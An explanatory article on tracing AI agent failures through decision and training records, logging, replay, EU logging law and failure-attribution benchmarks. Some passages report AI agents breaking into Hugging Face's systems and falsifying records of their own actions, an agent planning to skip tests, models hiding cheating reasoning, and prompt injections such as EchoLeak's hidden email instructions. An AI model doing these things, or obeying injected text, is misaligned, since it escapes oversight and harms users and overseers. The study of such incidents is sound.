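# Can retraining fix an AI system's bad behaviour when its decisions were not recorded?

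## Retraining after a failure, and the two questions of attribution

Post-hoc retraining means training an AI model further after people have seen it fail, to stop the same failure from recurring. When an ordinary program pays out the wrong sum, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code and correct it. A trained model has no such line to correct because its behaviour came from training, so its developers usually try to change it by training it again.

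To target that training, they need to know what caused the failure. Finding the cause is called attribution, and it relies on two kinds of stored evidence. A decision record covers one run of a system: its inputs and context, model version and settings, calls to other software, outputs and outcome. A training record covers how the model was made: the data, rewards, configuration and copies of the model saved during training. Either record may be incomplete or missing.

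### What training changes

A current AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a repeated process in which the model makes a mistake on an example and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Ananthaswamy, in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, describes the algorithm as dividing the blame for the error among the model's parameters, which are mostly weights, and then changing each one very slightly so that the same input would produce a smaller error.

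Pre-training runs this process over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the result. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as transcripts of good customer service. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Retraining after a failure can use either method, and both produce a new set of weights.

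Developers build the model into a larger system before deployment, which is when people start using it for real work. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a system whose software lets the model act through tools, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. Failures happen in the whole system, but retraining changes only the model. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, and a conversation affects them only if someone later adds it to the training data.

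### Why the weights hold no trace of a past decision

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders, fetch the refund policy, issue refunds and send messages. One afternoon it refunds €180 for headphones bought 74 days earlier, although the shop allows refunds only within 30 days. The manager wants to know why, and the shop still has the exact weights that were running that afternoon.

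Those weights cannot settle the matter, because the output at each step depends on three other things as well:

output = f(weights, context, sampling settings, surrounding software)

You cannot infer the other factors from the weights and the output alone, because many combinations of those factors lead to the same refund.

The context is everything the model receives as input at that step, including any system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, inserts the company's rules word for word in the system prompt. An agent built this way takes its refund window from the prompt. If the window there were 90 days instead of 30, the same weights ought to approve the refund for the headphones.

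A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and software then picks one, partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how far the pick may stray from the most probable token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but the output often still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size, which varies with traffic, can change the order of the additions. The agent's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Engineers can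 write the underlying routines so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but this does little to help reproduce a run that took place before they did so.

Whether a model's output becomes a payment depends on the surrounding software. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a simulated refund desk whose refund tool checks that the order exists and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. The tool does not check whether the customer is eligible. If it did, the same decision to refund an ineligible customer would have ended in an error message.

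The manager could also ask the agent why it paid. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* warns against taking the answer seriously. The blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit advice it had never given, which was to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The blogger objects to people treating a chatbot's apologies as reflection on something it did. A model writes such an explanation from scratch, and it has no record of the earlier run to consult unless someone supplies the log.

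### Two questions and an older problem

The manager's "why" contains two questions. The first is which step in the run caused the wrongful payment. Failure attribution is the search for that step and the component responsible, and the step at which the failure became settled is called the decisive step. The second question is what in the model's training disposed it to act that way. The cause may be the rewards or particular training examples. Training data attribution deals with the examples by estimating how much each one contributed to a behaviour.

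Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make a similar distinction in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. System factors make an agent prone to fail, and contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or an unavailable tool, trigger the failure. The factors closest to the harm are what they call cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System factors include the system prompt and the surrounding code as well as training, so even a lasting tendency to fail need not come from the weights.

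Answering one question does not answer the other. If the shop's software gave the agent an old policy with a 90-day window, the decisive step was retrieving that document, and the training may need no correction, since a faultless model would have paid too. In other cases the run explains little. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and looking for a faulty step in any one conversation would not have explained why. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but even OpenAI offered this only as a possibility.

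The same difficulty arose with a real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, where the company's Claude model ran a small office store for about a month. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic had the messages, so it could see how the giveaways came about, but it was harder to establish why the model agreed so readily. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests, but also thought that many of the mistakes came from inadequate prompts and business tools. Its proposed repairs address both causes, with better prompts and tools in the near term and possibly reinforcement learning on business decisions later.

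Both questions are forms of a problem that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described in 1961 as credit assignment. The problem is how a learning machine should divide the credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. A game of chess, for example, ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked whether each decision in a task with a million of them could receive a millionth of the credit. That works when the decisions are nearly independent, but machines of that sort can solve only simple problems. One early program generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple computer and strengthened the individual instructions that had appeared in successful ones. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because the program credited instructions individually, when the credit belonged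 to groups of instructions that worked together.

Minsky's remedy was to define success locally, so that a learner gets information from each subgoal as well as from the final result. The simplest learner he describes also has to remember which decisions it made before the reward arrived. For a deployed agent, a decision record keeps that information.

Newer systems still have this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck and finds it harder for agents that work over many turns than for models that reason through a single answer. One reason is that a reward given at the end of a long conversation does not identify the step that led to it. In τ-bench, for example, an agent that breaks any policy rule receives a reward of zero, even if it did what the customer asked.

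### The repair cycle with a full record

In the first case, the shop kept all its records. Its engineers detect the failure, reproduce it, find the step that caused it, trace the disposition behind it, change the training and verify the result. Each stage uses a different part of the records.

Detecting a failure requires the outcome and a rule to compare it with. An auditor can find the headphones refund by comparing the payments ledger with the order dates. The agent's messages would be a poor substitute for the ledger because they can be false. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes support-desk tasks in which an agent can wrongly tell a customer that the finance department has a request nobody sent there. The choice of rule also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a check for refunds that exceed what the customer paid,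 which would miss this one because €180 was the correct price. Another of its checks flags agents that accept false claims of authority without verification, but the auditor needs the conversation to apply it.

The engineers then try to reproduce the failure by replaying the agent's run from a recorded point. They need the full context, the exact versions of the model and its software, the sampling settings and whatever the tools returned. One replay proves little when the outcome depends partly on chance, so they run twenty. The agent might pay in fourteen of them.

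The engineers go through the intermediate record to find the decisive step. The agent had fetched the right policy and the right purchase date. The customer then wrote that a member of staff had already approved the refund, and the agent paid without looking for the approval. When the engineers delete the customer's sentence and replay the run another twenty times, the agent declines the refund every time. This is good evidence that the claim triggered the payment, and that the decisive step was accepting it without checking.

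The engineers next check the training record. In the fine-tuning data they find several hundred transcripts in which human staff honoured this kind of claim. The staff could see the approvals on another screen, but the transcripts didn't include that screen, so the model learned to pay on the customer's word. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before these transcripts were added declines the refund. Without the checkpoint and the log of what changed after it, the transcripts would be only a plausible cause.

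Once they know the cause, the engineers add the missing approval checks to the transcripts and fine-tune again from the earlier checkpoint. They could also change the rewards. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how one team turned observed faults in a customer-support agent into training penalties. Assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and wrote comments, from which the team drew up 14 candidate checks for recurring errors. The team kept a check only if more than 5% of the model's answers triggered it and the model's rate was clearly above that of human operators. It weighted breaches of mandatory rules and restricted disclosures most heavily. This method needs a good record of the answers, but the engineers don't have to trace a fault to the data that taught it, because the penalties discourage the fault whatever its source.

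To verify the fix, the engineers need test cases that they kept out of the retraining, along with the old model's results on them. The test should include the original incident, reworded versions of it, and customers who really do have an approval. Without those customers, a model that now refuses everybody would pass the test, even though it would be useless to the shop.

### The same refund with only the final message

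Now suppose the shop saved nothing from the run except the agent's last message: "I've refunded your €180. Sorry about the wait!" The accounts confirm the payment. At least five explanations are consistent with both the message and the payment.

| Possible cause | What happened in the run | Missing evidence | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread policy | The agent had the 30-day rule and misapplied it | Policy text and intermediate steps | Training on applying the rule |
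| Stale document | The software supplied an old policy with a 90-day window | The version of the document retrieved | Replace the document |
| Injected instruction | Text in a message or an order note posed as an authorisation | The full text of every input | Isolate untrusted text; train the model to verify such claims |
| Software bug | The agent declined, but faulty code issued the payment and sent a standard confirmation in its name | Tool calls and the tools' responses | Correct the code |
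| Learned habit | Training had favoured giving way to customers | Comparison runs and the training record | Change the data or the rewards |

These causes can also overlap. One benchmark task on Era by Eon plants a comment in a support ticket where the customer claims that a staff member already agreed to a full refund. The comment counts as an injected instruction, but it works only on a model that is somewhat disposed to believe it. The fully recorded version of the headphones case turned out the same way. A habit may also be stored outside the weights. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents that keep memories of earlier cases, and one risk it covers is that an agent remembers full refunds for lost packages and extends them to customers who signed for the goods. The direct repair in that case is to delete or correct the memory.

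The shop's engineers can still experiment. They can invent a conversation, run the agent on it and see whether it pays a refund. If it does, they have learned that the invented cause can produce such a refund, but not that it produced this one, and two or three of the other candidates may pass the same test. A wrong guess can also do harm. Suppose the policy document was out of date, but the engineers blame the model and train it to refuse any refund after 30 days. That training teaches it to disregard the policy it is given, and if the shop later adopts a 90-day window, the agent may turn away customers who qualify.

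Ezell and colleagues faced this kind of gap when they tried to explain EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from public information. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email and the lack of an effective filter, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Training the model to recognise such commands would address the first fault, but would do little for a model that already recognises them and complies.

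## What a decision record contains and why it is often missing

To find out which fault let EchoLeak work, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the prompts that passed between its components, the model's written reasoning and its outputs. They would also want the change log for Microsoft's defences, to judge whether the patch addressed the right fault. Microsoft's public notices include none of this.

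A good decision record lets someone who was not present work out what the system did and, ideally, run it again from the same point.

### What each field is for

Ezell and colleagues take their approach from accident investigation. Aviation investigators sort the causes of an accident into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the practices of the organisation behind it. For agents, Ezell and colleagues group causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each item in a record to the kinds of cause it can reveal. The table below follows that matching, except for the outcome, which they do not list separately.

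| Field | Question it answers | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and retrieved documents | What information did the agent have? | Contextual |
| System prompt | Which standing instructions applied? | System |
| Logs of the surrounding software | What did other code add, remove or block? | System |
| Model and software version, sampling settings | Which system ran, and can engineers run it again? | All three, mainly through replay |
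| Reasoning text | What did the model write before it acted? | All three |
| Tool calls | What did the agent try to do? | All three |
| Tool results and errors | What came back? | Contextual |
| Outcome | Was there a failure, and how serious was it? | None by itself |

Recorded inputs are useful only if they are the exact text the model received. If the shop's log holds a link to the refund policy, engineers who follow it will see today's policy, which may differ from the one the agent read.

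The system prompt needs its own entry because a developer can change it without changing the model. In May 2025 xAI modified the prompt of its Grok chatbot, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's saved copy of such a conversation would not have shown the cause, because it would not have included the system prompt.

Other software can also cut or block text on its way to and from the model, so each component should keep its own log. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. The model's input may look complete, so an engineer would find the gap only by comparing that input with what the terminal printed.

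Another example is a support agent that looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the request because it has received too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. If the log shows the rejection, engineers can raise the limit or have the agent try again. Otherwise, they may mistake the generic advice for a weakness in the model and retrain it unnecessarily. Some evidence about tools never passes through the agent, such as whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

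Engineers need the version and settings to replay a decision, though these explain little by themselves. The settings include the temperature and the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. Knowing the exact version also lets investigators group incidents from the same system and notice when an apparent one-off is part of a pattern.

The outcome of a decision usually appears later and in a different place. The agent can issue a refund in seconds, but the complaint or audit may come weeks later. The shop can connect the outcome to the decision if it gives each run an identifier and copies it into the payments ledger.

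Cognitive errors are the hardest causes to identify. In the headphones refund, the agent might have overlooked the purchase date (observation), mistaken the customer's claim for proof of approval (understanding), noticed that the approval was missing and paid anyway (decision-making), or decided to refuse and then called the wrong tool (action). The inputs and the tool call are the same in all four cases, so the engineers would need the reasoning text or further experiments to tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues use these terms without assuming that agents think as people do.

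### Why the record is missing

Storage is one reason. A single chatbot reply takes up little space, but an agent's software typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, then storing the full input at each of n steps takes

k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, logging the whole conversation at every step takes 2.55 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for logging only what each step added. The shorter log is enough if it also records anything the software trimmed or summarised to keep the conversation within the model's length limit.

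Operators of busy services often save money by logging only a sample of their traffic. This is good enough for tracking average speed or error rates, but bad for rare failures. With a 1% sample, the headphones refund would have had a 99% chance of not being logged. Some monitoring tools keep every request that ends in an error, but the refund ended in a successful payment. Sampling individual steps is worse than sampling whole runs, because it leaves gaps within a run. If the logger keeps each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a run of twenty steps is recorded in full with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

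Privacy is a better reason for deleting logs. An agent's log may contain names, addresses, medical details or company secrets. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. If a customer discovered a failure after 30 days, the provider's copy would normally be gone. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored nothing by default. Even when a log exists, the people who need it may be unable to see it. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2025 postmortem that its privacy controls had kept its engineers from seeing conversations they needed to reproduce faults.

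Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer where the stakes are higher, for instance when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. For zero-retention agreements, they propose strict eligibility rules, which could at least reduce misuse. But the organisations with the best reasons to want zero retention, such as hospitals and banks, are also places where a failure can do a lot of harm.

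A record can also fail to identify which model ran. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name, and can change which model that name refers to without the customer doing anything. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the same name after the April 2025 update that made it flatter people. A shop that logged only that name could not tell which version had produced a given answer, except perhaps by comparing dates with OpenAI's announcements. Many providers also offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed. Logging a dated version helps until the provider withdraws it, but doesn't capture changes to the provider's filters or other software.

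Finally, the record may be split between the shop and the provider. The shop has its system prompt, policy document, order database and refund tool. The provider has the weights, the software that runs them and often the full reasoning text, which many providers withhold from their customers or only summarise. The shop therefore needs the provider's help to replay the model's side of the run, and the provider can't tell from its own data whether the customer was entitled to a refund. Users may hold other details, such as their browser settings or the permissions they gave the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share these voluntarily, as many software companies already do after a crash.

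### Whether the record can be trusted

Engineers can protect a log by making it append-only, so that the software accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. A common way to expose tampering is to chain the entries together with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry number i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an early entry alters every fingerprint after it. An auditor who keeps a separate copy of the latest fingerprint can recompute the chain and detect the change. The copy has to be stored where no one who can rewrite the log, including the agent, can change it.

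This protects an entry only after the software has written it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some of them tried to falsify records of their own actions. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

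METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a less reassuring result in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had given it. The falsified entries were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to different logs from the transcripts METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

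An append-only store would not have helped, because it only prevents later changes and these entries were false from the start. A better defence is a second record that the agent cannot influence. In the shop's case this is the payments ledger, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log of its tool calls.

Even an unaltered copy of a model's reasoning text can mislead. It is good evidence of what the model wrote before it acted, but it does not prove why the model acted. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

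The text can still be very useful. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. That plan would have been much harder to establish from the agent's actions alone. But developers can spoil this evidence through training. Ezell and colleagues report that models penalised for reasoning about such cheating could learn to hide it. Replaying a decision without the suspect sentence, as in the shop example, is a stronger test of what caused it than the model's own explanation.

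### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes logging rules that do not yet apply as of December 2026. They cover only high-risk systems, which are either AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both categories.

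*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must at least cover the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could arguably comply with logs too sparse for a replay. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even full logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight.

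Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, so these duties alone do not bring together a record split between the two.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles in July 2026. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance. Such an order can prevent further deletion but cannot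 restore logs already deleted.

*Article 73*, on reporting serious incidents such as a death or serious damage to property, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because it too covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

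The article also requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action after reporting. But the provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the deployed model to see whether the fault disappears would be such an alteration, especially if the provider did not keep the old weights. The provider has to notify the authorities but does not need their permission, so the rule need not delay a repair for long.

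Data-protection law can conflict with the need to keep decision records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations can reduce the conflict by replacing names with codes and restricting access, but they cannot remove it entirely, because the details that explain a failure may also identify a customer.

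A court can override a company's deletion policy, as a copyright case in the United States showed. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention agreements. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge formally lifted the order in October. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion practices but had to keep the logs it had already saved. The order was meant to preserve evidence of what ChatGPT had written, not to make past runs reproducible.

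### What outside investigators need

A complete record doesn't help people who can't see it. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they rarely include logs. Companies can investigate with their own records, but Ezell and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to publish their findings.

METR set out its own proposal in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or the original environments, and to be able to interview staff. To look for causes in training, they would use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations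 would include ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, published in August, was much smaller. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The team could study what the agents did, but the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. OpenAI reviewed its own training runs separately.

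The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask OpenAI for data. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. Most of the transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimated that it had records of slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the message board they had improvised to coordinate. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

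Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. One agent's summary also failed to make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

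OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, and it limited the team to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment for the work. It said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

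About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR also could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. These restrictions were a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but they prevented the investigators from replaying the agents' decisions with the evidence changed. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still run those tests.

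## Locating the fault in a failed run

Even with a good record, someone still has to find the fault. The first task is to identify which component failed, and the second is to identify the step, because retraining changes only the model, and faults in other software can make a sound model look bad. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when users complained that its Claude models had become worse. In both, the causes were outside the models' weights.

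### Faults outside the model

In August 2025 a growing number of users reported poor answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes these answers to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error more common from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

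The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The third bug was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, and it sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

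Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the bugs. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing conversations they needed, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic eventually corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to a more exact way of selecting tokens. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

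In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three product changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits had made the interface seem frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April after users objected.

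The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

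The third change, made on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

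Retraining would have been the wrong repair in both episodes. The compiler bug acted after the model had computed its probabilities, so training could not have removed it. Training Claude on the forgetful sessions might have taught it to compensate, for instance by rereading files before every edit, and it could have kept doing so needlessly after the engineers fixed the bug behind the forgetting. The prompt instruction is less clear-cut, because Opus 4.7, the newest model at the time, was wordier than its predecessor, and Anthropic also used training to make it more concise. But the prompt caused the drop in coding quality, and deleting a line from it is much easier than training a model.

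Running the same weights by a different route can help show whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it. In 2026 Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API, through which developers call the model directly, was working normally, which pointed to Claude Code instead of the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also concluded that the faults lay in the surrounding software and not in the models. In 2025, the second and third bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud platforms. To make such comparisons, engineers need to know which platform, server and software version handled each request, and a conversation transcript doesn't include this.

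### Defining the decisive step

When the evidence does point to an agent's behaviour, the next task is to find the step. Most research on failure attribution studies systems of several agents with different roles, such as planning, searching the web or checking results. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write τ for a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now imagine correcting the action that agent i took at step t. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones change to follow correctly from the new action. Call the result τ′(i, t). The original action was a decisive error if

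Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0.

A run may contain several decisive errors, and the decisive step is the earliest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. For them, the decisive step is the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails.

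The two definitions can disagree when an agent misses a chance to correct an error. Suppose the online shop adds a second agent that must check every refund, and this checker approves the headphones refund without looking at the purchase date. Under the 2025 definition, the decisive step is the first agent's decision, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would assign the step to the checker, because the shop could still have avoided the payment until the check failed. In their own example, an agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, and they hold the verifier responsible. The choice of definition determines whether retraining would target the first agent's trust in customers' claims or the checker's failure to look at purchase dates, though the shop might want to correct both.

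In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which nobody repairs before the run ends. If an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, they blame the step that gave the instruction. In one of their runs, an agent planning a trip mistakes nightly accommodation prices for the total price of two nights. Later checks correct a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities but not the accommodation price, so the original misreading is still the decisive step.

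None of these definitions is easy to apply strictly. A model's output is partly random, so there is nearly always some unlikely continuation that would succeed, and failure is seldom inevitable before the end. The 2025 formula, by contrast, assumes that every step after the correction goes right, so even a mistake that the system soon repaired could count as decisive. In practice, people have to judge which mistake mattered.

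Human annotators find it slow to locate the fault in a failed run, and they often disagree. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Of these, 126 are short runs that average about nine steps, and 58 are long runs that average about 52. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. LongRCA contains 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements and removed runs that remained ambiguous. Each remaining run has one official answer, but a reasonable person might still have chosen a different step.

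### Searching the recorded run

TraceElephant is useful for comparing search methods because its traces, the recorded runs, include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs of three systems and kept the 220 that failed. Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 came from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an agent called the orchestrator. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules the benchmark treats as separate components. The researchers collected the traces by placing a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and reply. This left the agents' own code unchanged, so a company could add similar logging to an existing system.

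Three experts labelled the failures. Chen and colleagues measured the experts' initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

The simplest way to automate the search is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. This takes one request, but the model can overlook a small detail in a long trace.

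In a binary search, the model judges which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left. A run of 100 steps takes about seven judgments. One wrong judgment makes the search fail, because it never returns to the half it discarded. If each judgment has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the search succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

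A step-by-step search shows the model one step at a time and stops at the first step the model judges wrong. A false alarm therefore ends the search too early. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the search has only a 0.95²⁹, or 23%, chance of reaching an error at step 30. The model can also miss an early error that looks reasonable until later steps expose it.

Chen and colleagues also tried an agent that navigates the trace. It has one tool that lists what every step produced and another that opens the full input and output of any step, so it can follow a suspicious result back to its source without reading everything at once. The table gives average accuracy on TraceElephant when the method is also given the correct answer to the task.

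| Method | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Navigating agent | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Navigating agent with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

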